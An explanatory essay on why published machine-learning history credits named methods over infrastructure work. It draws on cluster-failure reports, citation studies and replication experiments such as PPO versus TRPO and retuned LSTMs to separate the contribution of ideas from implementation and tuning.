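# Why published machine learning history credits named ideas over infrastructure work

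## Named ideas, infrastructure work and the argument about credit

Histories of machine learning usually present progress as a series of named ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's large language models, and Adam, a procedure for adjusting a network during training. They give far less space to the software, computer clusters and data pipelines that made large training runs possible. Some researchers and engineers think this leaves a distorted picture of what caused progress. If they are right, it may also distort forecasts of AI, because what people expect depends on whether they attribute past progress to a few brilliant ideas or to bigger and better-run clusters.

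### What goes into training a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures its prediction error, called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this with new batches for weeks or months.

That loop needs a method, meaning the network's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters. It needs data, which people have to collect, clean and mix in chosen proportions, and chips, nearly always graphics processing units (GPUs), to do the arithmetic. A very large model doesn't fit on one GPU, and training it on one would take too long, so the loop also needs software that spreads the work over thousands of GPUs and keeps them synchronized.

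Keeping the GPUs in step is hard because they have to exchange results constantly. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe NCCLX, the software Meta wrote to handle this exchange on clusters that fill several buildings. A message between two buildings takes about 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Compared with Nvidia's standard library, NCCLX cut the time for each training step of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12% and started jobs on about 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster.

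A single broken GPU can also halt the whole job. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Engineers therefore save the complete state of the training run at intervals so they can restart from the last save.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of what goes wrong. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, the company's monitoring system caught 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung. Engineers stopped jobs by hand another 9,582 times, mostly to improve the code or try new settings. In one case, some GPUs were producing wrong numbers without reporting any error, and finding them took more than eight hours of stress tests. With this system in place, a three-month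 job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

### The terms of the dispute

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. These categories describe the daily work of staff. The dispute about credit needs some further terms because it concerns what outsiders see afterwards.

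A *named idea* is a method with a name and a paper to cite. *Infrastructure work*, or systems work, is building and running the software, hardware clusters and data pipelines used to train and serve models. *Credit* is public recognition, through citations, authorship, prizes or a place in histories. The *contribution* of a piece of work is how much worse the result would have been without it. Work can receive more or less credit than its contribution warrants, and the complaint about machine learning's history is that this has happened.

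In forecasting, a *breakthrough* is a single advance that yields a large share of progress and that more resources alone would not have supplied. *Scaling* means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters with existing methods. Favaro and Clark count the transformer among a few "eureka!" moments that arrive years apart. In between, they write, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Much infrastructure work consists of this fixing, which fits neither term well because it takes more than extra resources but is not a breakthrough.

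People who argue about credit tend to merge the question of whether a piece of work is an idea or infrastructure with the question of whether it has a name. There are named and unnamed examples of both ideas and infrastructure.

| | Has a name and a paper | Has neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Idea** | The transformer | Skipping troublesome batches of data when the loss suddenly jumps |
| **Infrastructure** | NCCLX | The supercomputer OpenAI used from 2022 |

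The batch-skipping trick changes the training procedure, so it counts as an idea, though a modest one. Wan and colleagues cover it in part of a sentence. Lockwood writes in *Microsoft supercomputers*, a catalogue of the systems Microsoft has built, that very little has been said about the 2022 machine.

The rows are much harder to tell apart than the columns. Ling points out in *Value of "engineering" in research* that the transformer's designers had engineering motives, because the older recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and so waste hardware that can do many things at once.

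### FlashAttention, a hard case

FlashAttention is software that is somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. It speeds up attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each word in a text to every other word. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), attention produces an *N* × *N* grid of scores. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a tiny, fast one on the chip. Standard code writes the whole grid to the slow memory and reads it back, and these transfers take up most of the running time.

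*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids sending the full grid of scores to slow memory. The program cuts the inputs into blocks small enough for the fast memory and finishes the calculation for each block there. It keeps a running maximum and a running total, which are enough to combine the blocks into the exact answer. It recomputes the scores when training uses them again.

Standard attention needs on the order of *Nd* + *N*² accesses to slow memory, where *N* is the number of words in the input and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. FlashAttention needs on the order of *N*²*d*²/*M*, where *M* is the size of the fast memory. This is much lower because, in practice, *d*² is many times smaller than *M*. In a test on the language model GPT-2, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from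 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 days with the widely used HuggingFace code. All three versions predicted text equally well.

FlashAttention looks like infrastructure work because it produces the same trained model in less time. Dao and colleagues call their two main techniques well established, and they say each new variant takes "significant engineering effort" in low-level GPU code. But FlashAttention also has a name, a paper and theorems, so it meets the definition of a named idea, and researchers have cited it heavily. Four years later, the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) still discusses it by name and describes its family of algorithms as "a shift in perspective".

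Dao's team started from existing Nvidia code, which was the same kind of work on the same problem, but their paper gives it only a few lines in the acknowledgments, where they thank Young-Jun Ko for explaining his implementation. Ling, who works on character animation, recalls people saying that an eightfold improvement in training time was not worth mentioning in a paper. Such cases suggest that having a name and a paper may matter more for credit than whether the work is an idea or infrastructure.

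However, before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had published a way of computing attention in blocks that saved a similar amount of memory but ran no faster than standard attention. FlashAttention added speed, and some of its fame presumably comes from that. A single case that people know about because it is famous cannot establish how much the name contributed to that fame.

### Under-credited or hard to replace

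People make two complaints about the neglect of infrastructure work. The credit complaint is that it contributed more than its recognition suggests. The scarcity complaint is that good infrastructure work was rarer, or harder to replace, than people think.

Most writing on the subject is about credit. Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in deep learning*, was inclined to credit the 2012 leap in image recognition to the thousands of engineers who had made chips faster and cheaper. Sochat (2024), in *Infrastructure Engineering*, calls the infrastructure engineer an undervalued role across research. Bennett et al. similarly say that what they call team infrastructure roles bring vital expertise to science generally but fit poorly into its traditional structures. None of this shows how hard it would have been to find someone else to do the work.

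The two complaints can differ widely, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model is worth nothing unless it has both an inventor's idea and a competent engineering team. Removing either one loses all the value, so by that test each made the full contribution. The credit could instead be divided using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each participant the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival. Here, the inventor and the team each get half.

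Now suppose that nine equally good teams are available and any one of them would do. The inventor's arrival completes the model unless the inventor comes first, which happens one time in ten. The inventor's share is therefore nine tenths, and the nine teams split the remaining tenth. The share has changed only because a team is easier to find, and engineering is still necessary, since there is no model without a team.

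The deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers fell out with his academic advisor over how to assign credit for ideas. The advisor thought that only the first person to publish an idea counted. In a 2017 blog post, Dettmers separated credit for discovering an idea from credit for its impact, and argued that impact depends equally on having the idea, communicating it and making it work. Even so, in his scheme one inventor gets a third of the credit, while a thousand people who implement the idea share a third, or a three-thousandth each. A reader commenting on the post suggested using the Shapley value to divide credit.

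The complaint about contribution and the complaint about scarcity need different evidence. FlashAttention's training time of 2.7 days, compared with 4.7, measures contribution but not how many other people could have written the code. A shortage of cluster engineers would be evidence of scarcity, but it wouldn't show how much worse the models would have been with a less skilled team.

### The argument in five premises

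The argument that the published record misleads forecasters runs as follows.

1. Researchers cite named methods more readily than they cite other work.
2. Teams never publish much of their systems work in a form that anyone can cite.
3. Companies have disclosed less about how they train their models since 2020. Data Center Dynamics' *As OpenAI releases GPT-4, Microsoft details Azure AI infrastructure behind it* quotes a well-known example, the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI declined to describe the model's hardware, training compute or training method.
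4. People who write histories of the field build them from what others have published.
5. Forecasters rely on those histories when they judge how AI progresses.

The conclusion is that forecasters have skewed evidence on whether further progress needs breakthroughs or mainly more scaling.

Each premise can fail separately, and some failures weaken the argument more than others. If forecasters work from measurements of computing power and ignore the histories, the fifth premise is false, and the record could be badly skewed without misleading them. All five premises are about what gets recorded and read, but the argument also assumes that the missing work contributed a lot, since omitting minor work would not skew the record.

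### The case that the record is roughly right

Opponents can dispute that assumption. They can argue that ideas are scarce, that companies can buy competent engineering, and that a history is therefore right to concentrate on ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of the AI company SSI, gave some of the best support for this view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People in Silicon Valley like to say that ideas are cheap and execution is everything. Sutskever granted that this is partly true, but repeated a retort he had seen online: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" He thought there were now more AI companies than ideas. He also said that the big ideas needed little hardware at first, citing the transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64 GPUs.

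Engineering, by contrast, spreads easily. OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016), which Sutskever co-wrote, said that open-source tools let anyone build great deep learning infrastructure. Meta and ByteDance have each built software to keep enormous training runs alive, which suggests that if one team had not managed it, another would have. AI is also making the work easier. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs there, Claude traced the fault in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Favaro and Clark say that the human advantage, for now, lies in research judgment, such as choosing which problems matter.

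Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that machine learning research already neglects ideas in favor of benchmark-driven engineering and idealized theory.

This is a good argument against the scarcity complaint, but a much weaker one against the credit complaint. The same OpenAI post calls the quality of a group's infrastructure "a multiplier on progress", and a multiplier matters even if it is easy to obtain. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only because people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Ideas can have substitutes too. Rabe and Staats reached the blockwise approach to attention before FlashAttention, so an opponent who discounts engineering because someone else would have done it should discount ideas for the same reason.

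How easily a company can buy engineering also depends on the year. Microsoft, one of the world's biggest cloud companies, was not sure it could build the very large cluster OpenAI needed without it breaking, according to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023). GPT-4 later took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. The article adds that such work has since become easier. Engineering that a company can buy today may have been very hard to find when the models in the histories were new.

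## Why publication and citation favour a named method

The argument's first premise is that researchers cite named methods more readily than other work. The selection begins before citation, at peer review, because reviewers prefer some kinds of contribution to others.

### What reviewers look for

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each submission. Owen Lockwood, in *In Defense of the Paper* (2021), argued that these reviewers want a record score on a standard test and a theoretical explanation for it. A student might set the record by trying hundreds of combinations of settings, which researchers call "grad student descent". Trial and error isn't a publishable method, so in Lockwood's account the student credits the gain to a more substantial-sounding change in the algorithm. Lockwood was writing about incentives and did not count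 how often this happens. To find out whether the credit was wrong in a particular case, someone has to rerun the experiment and vary the algorithm and the settings separately.

Infrastructure work, such as a faster way of loading data, gives reviewers very little theory to assess, even when a team could not have trained its record-setting model without it.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues examined which qualities successful papers emphasize. They took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and labeled every quality presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles, added labels while reading ten randomly chosen papers, and then worked through the whole set of more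 than 3,500 sentences. The final list had 59 qualities.

Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. A second annotator labeled 40% of the papers. Annotators agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

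Authors claimed efficiency at least as often as novelty, which counts against the view that the field looks down on engineering. But they mostly claimed novelty for a method or a theoretical result, and by efficiency they usually meant being able to train something larger. Birhane and colleagues quote a sentence from a paper on IMPALA, a system that spreads the training of an AI agent over thousands of machines. Much of that is infrastructure work, but the paper presented it at a top conference under an acronym and claimed it was new.

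These figures describe how researchers present their work in highly cited papers. They can't show which qualities led to the citations, because Birhane and colleagues did not label a comparison group of rarely cited papers.

### How a name collects citations

A name lets other authors refer to a published contribution in a word or two. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the text of about a million papers, most of them in physics, for catchphrases. These are phrases that experts connect with one topic and, through it, with a small number of founding papers. One example is "quantum discord", a measure of correlation between quantum systems. Of 1,919 uses of the phrase alongside a citation, 1,916 belonged to the same topic.

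To measure how exclusively a phrase *w* points to particular papers, they used its conditional entropy, whose standard formula is

*S* = −Σ *P*(*d*|*w*) log *P*(*d*|*w*)

where *P*(*d*|*w*) is the share of the citations accompanying the phrase that go to paper *d*, and the sum runs over all papers. The result is zero if everyone who uses the phrase cites the same paper, and it rises as the citations spread out. "Quantum discord" scored about 4.07. "Quantum mechanics", which no single paper can claim, scored 6.73.

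Researchers don't always choose the phrase by which their paper becomes known. For 78.8% of the 880 founding papers in the study, the phrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, so other scientists probably attached it later. In machine learning, the FlashAttention paper has the name in its title, while the ResNet paper, which describes a design that made very deep networks trainable, is titled "Deep residual learning for image recognition". Either way, there has to be something distinct to name, and keeping a cluster running for three months rarely produces a phrase that can stand for the work.

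A citation also has to point to something, and in practice that is nearly always a paper. Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered the evidence in *Best practices in software citation*. In a sample of 90 biology articles, 31–43% of software mentions included a formal citation. Larger studies have found rates of 16–25%, with the lowest from *SoMeSci* (2021), a hand-labeled collection of 3,123 software mentions. When authors do cite software formally, they cite an article about it rather than the software itself 84–89% of the time.

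At those rates, 1,000 mentions of software would produce between 160 and 430 formal citations, of which only about 20 to 70 would go directly to the software. A program without a paper can receive only these direct citations. Van-Lane and colleagues note that the share of software use that gets cited is probably even lower, because the studies miss software that authors used without mentioning it. None of these figures comes from machine learning specifically, and citation habits differ between fields.

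Citation indexes can omit even correct citations. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) reviews work by Schindler and colleagues, who found that the index Semantic Scholar dropped 22.9% of direct references to software. Birhane and colleagues used the same index to choose their highly cited papers. Such losses also matter outside academic careers. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has used citation data to judge whether progress comes in a few big jumps.

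Early citations also tend to attract later ones. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work the "Matthew effect", and people now apply the term to papers as well. In a toy model, two equally useful papers start with two citations and one citation, and each new author cites one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. On average, the paper with the early lead keeps two thirds of the total, so after 300 more citations the expected count is 202 to 101. Work that has no paper can't gain citations in this model because it has none to start with.

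The model is exaggerated, since real authors also read and judge papers. But it shows why a small early advantage, such as a memorable name or an easy reference, could matter a lot later.

### Work too familiar to cite

Success can eventually reduce citations. A discovery can become such common knowledge that people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

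Meng and colleagues measured the effect by counting hidden citations, which are papers that use a topic's catchphrase without citing any of its founding papers. Founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8, though Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional. Twenty years after a founding paper appeared, the chance that someone mentioning the topic would cite it had fallen by about 20%. The chance was lower for topics that people mentioned more often (a rank correlation of −0.61) and was almost unrelated to how many citations the topic already had (0.02).

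This complicates the premise, because here the famous ideas are the ones losing citations. A history based on citation counts would understate cosmic inflation as well as compilers. But a hidden citation leaves the idea's name in the text, where a historian can find it, and in about 60% of cases the author cited another work that cites the founding paper. When someone uses a job scheduler without mentioning it, a historian has no name to find and no citation to follow.

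Meng and colleagues also found that authors may cite a tool or database but credit a concept in the text. For example, authors who cite the paper on ViennaRNA, a software package for analyzing RNA, often write about "RNA structure" without mentioning the package.

Most software relies on other packages, which rely on others in turn. Counting these dependencies is another way to see what science depends on, and it can include packages that no paper has described. In a 2024 study of biomedical software, which Mockus reviews, Brown and colleagues ranked packages by how much other software relied on them, directly or indirectly. The small plotting package isoband was in about the top 1%, although no paper in their data mentioned it. Two gene analysis packages, GSVA and MAST, ranked below the median despite having 2,000–3,000 mentions each.

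Mockus tried something similar across nearly all public code and placed PyTorch, the toolkit in which researchers write many neural networks, in a "largely invisible" tier of infrastructure. The label fits PyTorch poorly, since it is famous among researchers and has its own paper. The label also rests on limited data, because Mockus found so few usable links from papers to code that it was necessary to rank software by how many other programs depended on it. That measure's correlation with citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when Mockus matched programs to the papers naming them, and 0.13 when the programs themselves listed their papers. Mockus treats both results as preliminary.

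### What a language-model paper would cite

A team writing a paper about a language model it trained on a few thousand GPUs would cite earlier models, datasets and tests. It also has to decide which of the things it used in training deserve a reference.

Van-Lane and colleagues advise researchers to cite software when the work behind it was materially important to their results. They would usually leave out software with a generic function, such as an operating system or a compiler (which translates code into instructions for a chip). For software that other software calls in the background, they suggest citing only what played a "distinctive or dominant role". Their advice is meant for astronomers, but the same reasoning gives the imaginary team a plausible list of what to cite.

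| What the team used | What it does | Likely to appear in the references? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Design of the network | Yes |
| Adam | Rule for adjusting the parameters | Yes |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster on a GPU | Yes |
| Megatron-LM | Splits each layer of the network across several GPUs | Yes |
| PyTorch | Toolkit for writing and running the network | Probably |
| Communication library | Exchanges results between GPUs | Probably not |
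| Low-level chip code | Multiplies large grids of numbers on each GPU | Probably not |
| Job scheduler | Decides which machines run which job | No |
| Compiler and operating system | Let all the other software run | No |

Authors vary in what they cite, and a survey of actual reference lists might overturn some of these rows. But in these rows, the team cites software that it chose and could name, and omits software that came with the cluster or that PyTorch called in the background. The division is not between ideas and infrastructure, because FlashAttention, Megatron-LM and PyTorch are all software.

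Megatron-LM shows how a piece of infrastructure can be credited as a named method. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) present it as an approach to training transformers with billions of parameters, and they advertise that it needs no new compiler or changes to existing libraries. This is convenient for users, but it also means that the approach relies on a good deal of other people's engineering, which gets no further discussion because it already worked well enough.

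The communication library is the most doubtful row. A team using Meta's NCCLX on a very large cluster could easily argue that the library played a distinctive role, given how much time it saves. A team using Nvidia's standard library on a small cluster would have a weaker case. The compiler would fail the test on any cluster, even though nobody could train the model without one.

Work that is easy to replace earns little credit, and one standard compiler can usually replace another. That may be a reasonable way to assign credit, but it makes a reference list a poor guide to what a result depended on. Readers who use the list that way will underestimate the infrastructure.

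### Tools among the most-cited papers

Tools do well in citation rankings, so the system is not simply biased against them. In 2014 the journal *Nature* listed the 100 most-cited papers, using 58 million items in the Web of Science database. According to INSEAD's *top 100 most cited papers* (2014), three had more than 100,000 citations each, and all were biology papers from before 1980. They describe laboratory methods for measuring or separating proteins.

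Another *Nature* analysis, published in April 2025, listed the 25 most-cited papers since 2000. It ranked them by the median across five databases because the databases' counts differ so much. The ResNet paper came first, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, as Bela reports in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*. A table that mixed counts from different databases could therefore show one paper with more than twice the citations of another when the two are equally cited. Ranks from a single analysis are safer to compare. The table below has six of the 25 papers, including two on software from outside machine learning.

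| Paper | What it presents | Rank since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Design for very deep networks | 1 |
| Transformer | Network design behind large language models | 7 |
| AlexNet | Network for recognizing images | 8 |
| lme4 | Statistical software | 14 |
| "Deep Learning" | Review of the field | 16 |
| DESeq2 | Software for analyzing gene activity | 18 |

The ranks for the transformer, AlexNet and the review come from the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. In *Citations of our lme4 paper*, Bates (2025) reported lme4's rank and thanked its users for citing it. EMBL's *The usefulness of tools* gives DESeq2's rank, and DESeq2 was also 26th on *Nature*'s new all-time list. Two versions of CLUSTAL, a program for comparing genetic sequences, were 37th and 83rd on that list.

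Mockus reports that Li, Chen and Yan found in 2018 that users of lme4 cited more than ten different things in over 100 forms, so counting any one of them caught only about half of the citations. Its main paper still reached 14th place. Evidently, a tool can lose many citations to careless referencing and still be cited more than nearly every scientific idea of the century, as long as it has a standard paper.

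Much of the bias therefore seems to be against work without a paper rather than against infrastructure itself. *Nature*'s lists can't settle this because they rank only papers, so a communication library that nobody has written up could not appear on them however many people used it.

Besides having a paper, the tools that do appear are close to the final result. A biologist picks DESeq2, runs it and reports the output, so a reader who wants to check the result has to know about the tool. Nobody reading about a language model needs to know which scheduler assigned the machines. Even if that scheduler had an excellent paper, most authors would probably leave it out, as they do with compilers. Distance from the final result seems to be a second handicap, and it affects infrastructure more than most work.

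Even when a software tool is cited, a citation to its original paper credits only the people who wrote that paper. Others keep improving the tool for years, and Van-Lane and colleagues point out that anyone who joined later may get no credit. Unlike the transformer, PyTorch depends on this later work, because without maintenance it would soon stop working on new chips.

### Attempts to fix the problem

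One remedy is to make software easier to cite. Researchers published principles for doing so in 2016, and archives such as Zenodo now give each version of a program a permanent identifier. The results have been poor so far. In *Don't mention it*, Druskat and colleagues (2024) quote a 2019 finding that only 3.24% of Zenodo's software identifiers had received even one traceable citation. Many of those deposits were presumably small scripts that nobody else needed, so neglect doesn't fully explain the low figure. But according to Mockus's summary of their work, citation practice had not improved since 2015, and more than half of all mentions of software gave only its name.

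Van-Lane and colleagues think journal editors could change this fastest, by refusing papers that omit the software they used. They also suggest preprint servers could flag any paper that names a program in the text but not in the references. Neither step would help with software that authors never mention. The incentives are also weak, because most institutions give software little weight when they decide whom to hire or promote.

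Machine learning journals and conferences have also tried to give engineers more places to publish. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* opened a track for open-source software in 2007, the MLSys conference specializes in systems for machine learning, and recent NeurIPS calls for papers list infrastructure as a topic. The success of lme4, whose paper came out in a journal of statistical software, suggests that this approach can work very well.

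But these venues help only people whose work produces something they can describe as a contribution. ByteDance's engineers could write a paper about their monitoring system, but they could hardly write one about each of the thousands of failures it caught. Their paper also had to present a system that other researchers would find interesting. Listing infrastructure as a topic invites more such papers, but it doesn't stop reviewers from preferring the ones with a new method.

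### The complaint that ideas get too little credit

Diaz-Rodriguez's May 2026 position paper appears to contradict all this by arguing that the field neglects ideas. If reviewers already reward engineering too much, asking them to reward it more would be odd.

However, Diaz-Rodriguez uses "idea" in a narrower sense than a method with a name and a paper. An idea in this sense is a claim about how or why a learning system behaves, precise enough to predict a pattern that can be tested. For instance, mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, and the idea behind it predicts that the network's output will shift roughly evenly as the blend moves from one example to the other. A researcher can test that prediction on a modest network without beating any previous score.

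Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, and so reject small, clear experiments. The paper describes a hypothetical study of whether language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The researchers test prompts of up to 200 tokens on some older models and find the predicted pattern. Reviewers then ask for the newest models, longer prompts and a better benchmark score, though these would reveal little more about the mechanism. Large laboratories can meet such demands because they have the computers and enough people to divide up the work.

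Diaz-Rodriguez's examples of benchmark-driven engineering include AlexNet, ResNet and GPT-3, which are some of the most famous names in the field. ResNet is the paper at the top of *Nature*'s list. Someone who complains about neglected infrastructure would call it a celebrated idea, while Diaz-Rodriguez calls it engineering. Both can be right that other work gets too little credit, because a named system with a record score may take credit from the people who ran the cluster and from those who explained why such systems work.

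Diaz-Rodriguez argues from examples and earlier criticism, without data on which submissions reviewers accept, but does raise some good objections to the paper's proposal. Researchers can unconsciously design a small experiment to confirm the story they prefer, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to skew. Some people also think machine learning is closer to engineering than to basic science, so working systems are the right thing to reward. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that properly controlled experiments can be just as rigorous, and that even engineering fields need to understand mechanisms to keep progressing.

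The two complaints conflict over what reviewers should do. Diaz-Rodriguez wants them to stop rewarding scale unless it changes what a paper claims about how learning works. A paper on keeping 10,000 GPUs busy makes no such claim, so it would probably be even harder to publish under that rule.

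## Experiments that separate a named method from its implementation

Lockwood's student, who sets a record by trial and error and then credits a new algorithm, is hypothetical, but since 2017 researchers have rerun many real comparisons with better control of the settings and code. In several well-known cases, most of the gain came from something other than the named method.

### How a method gets credit for tuning

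Before training starts, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's parameters. A paper on a new method usually compares it with an older one, the baseline. If the researchers spend weeks adjusting the settings for their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper, the new method can score higher without being any better. Readers then credit the method with a gain that came from tuning. This can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally tune the thing they are developing.

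Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed the failure to identify what produced an improvement as one of four complaints about the field. Like Lockwood later, they blamed reviewers, whose taste for technical novelty leads authors to emphasize complex models when the improvement came from tuning, data preparation or a clever way of posing the problem. Some authors also introduce several changes at once without an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it added. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that overworked reviewers and a feeling that strong results excuse weak arguments made the problem worse, but they labeled this speculation.

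Small differences in tuning can look like large advances because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. In language modeling, the loss *L* falls with training compute *C* roughly as *L* ∝ *C*^(−α), so a small percentage change in loss corresponds to about 1/α times that percentage in compute. Some estimates of α are as low as 0.05. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss then corresponds to about 40% in compute.

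*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compares the optimizer Muon with a proposed variant. An optimizer is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, and Muon works on each layer's parameters as a whole matrix instead of one number at a time. The variant changes Muon's weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. When both versions used the same settings, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute as the variant to reach the same loss. When Xin tuned each version separately, ordinary Muon needed only 1.03 times as much. Most of the variant's apparent advantage came from shared settings that suited it better. Xin's models were tiny, with at most 15 million active parameters, and the share of the gain that survived tuning rose with model size from about 10% to 21%, so the variant may help more in large models.

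A fair comparison gives both methods the same tuning effort and compute, and changes one thing at a time. It also repeats some runs with different random starting points to show how much results vary by chance. This is a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists nine items researchers should tune before calling a baseline strong.

### Code changes missing from the paper

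Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied two methods for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Both methods limit how much the agent's behavior can change in one update. The older one, TRPO, imposes the limit as a constraint, which is costly to compute. PPO replaces the constraint with a simpler device called clipping. It takes the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of an action and maximizes the average of

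min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where *A* measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, the agent gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in a single update.

Engstrom and colleagues found that, besides clipping, the standard PPO code contains nine changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalizes what the agent observes and lowers the learning rate as training goes on. Many researchers believed that clipping explained why PPO did better than TRPO, so the team tested each method with and without such changes on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average.

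| Task | TRPO | TRPO with code changes | PPO without code changes | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

An ordinary comparison would use only the first and last columns of scores, which give PPO a lead of 470 points on Hopper. Switching the algorithm accounts for 99 of those points if the switch comes before the code changes and 47 if it comes after. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the algorithm 73 points, or about 16% of the lead. On Humanoid, TRPO with PPO's code changes scored highest. That result may slightly overstate TRPO's performance, because Engstrom and colleagues also gave it an extra adjustment of their own.

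They then removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of code changes to use without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as indistinguishable from full PPO. This is about right for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d, the third task, the score fell from 3,292 to 2,867 without clipping, well outside the margin of error.

### Retuning the old against the new

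In 2016, papers reported that two new language model designs had outperformed the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. The designs were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave all three designs the same number of parameters and used Google's automatic tuning service to choose the settings for each.

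Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the standard Penn Treebank text, the best published scores for models of about this size were 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the RHN and 64.0 for NAS. After Melis and colleagues tuned the models, the scores were 58.3, 62.2 and 59.7. All three improved, and the LSTM, the oldest design, now had the best score. It also scored best on a second dataset. On a third, it tied with the RHN, but they trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had, and didn't match the inventors' best score.

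Melis and colleagues thought the RHN gained least because its inventors had already tuned it well, though they couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs. The winning LSTM also used two other recent techniques, variational dropout and shared embeddings, each with its own paper. Removing either raised its perplexity by five or six points. Some of the credit taken from the new designs should therefore go to other named ideas, and only the rest to tuning.

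### Transformer modifications in a single codebase

The transformer soon replaced these models, and researchers proposed many improvements to it. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google. Where they could, they kept either the parameter count or the computation of each version roughly equal to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline.

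"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" (2021) found that most of the modifications it tested didn't help. The exceptions were mainly small changes, designs that were slower or had more parameters, and methods that Google researchers had invented in the same codebase. One of the small changes, the activation function SwiGLU, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Noam Shazeer, William Fedus and Yi Tay, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create several of the successful methods. Familiarity with the code may have helped those methods in ways that nobody wrote down.

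Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 methods to check the new implementations, and the six who replied all approved. The team kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from a change of optimizer for two methods, arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on them. Melis and colleagues had instead tuned them, and fixed settings can be unfair to a method that needs different ones. To check for this, Narang's team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at the same point in training.

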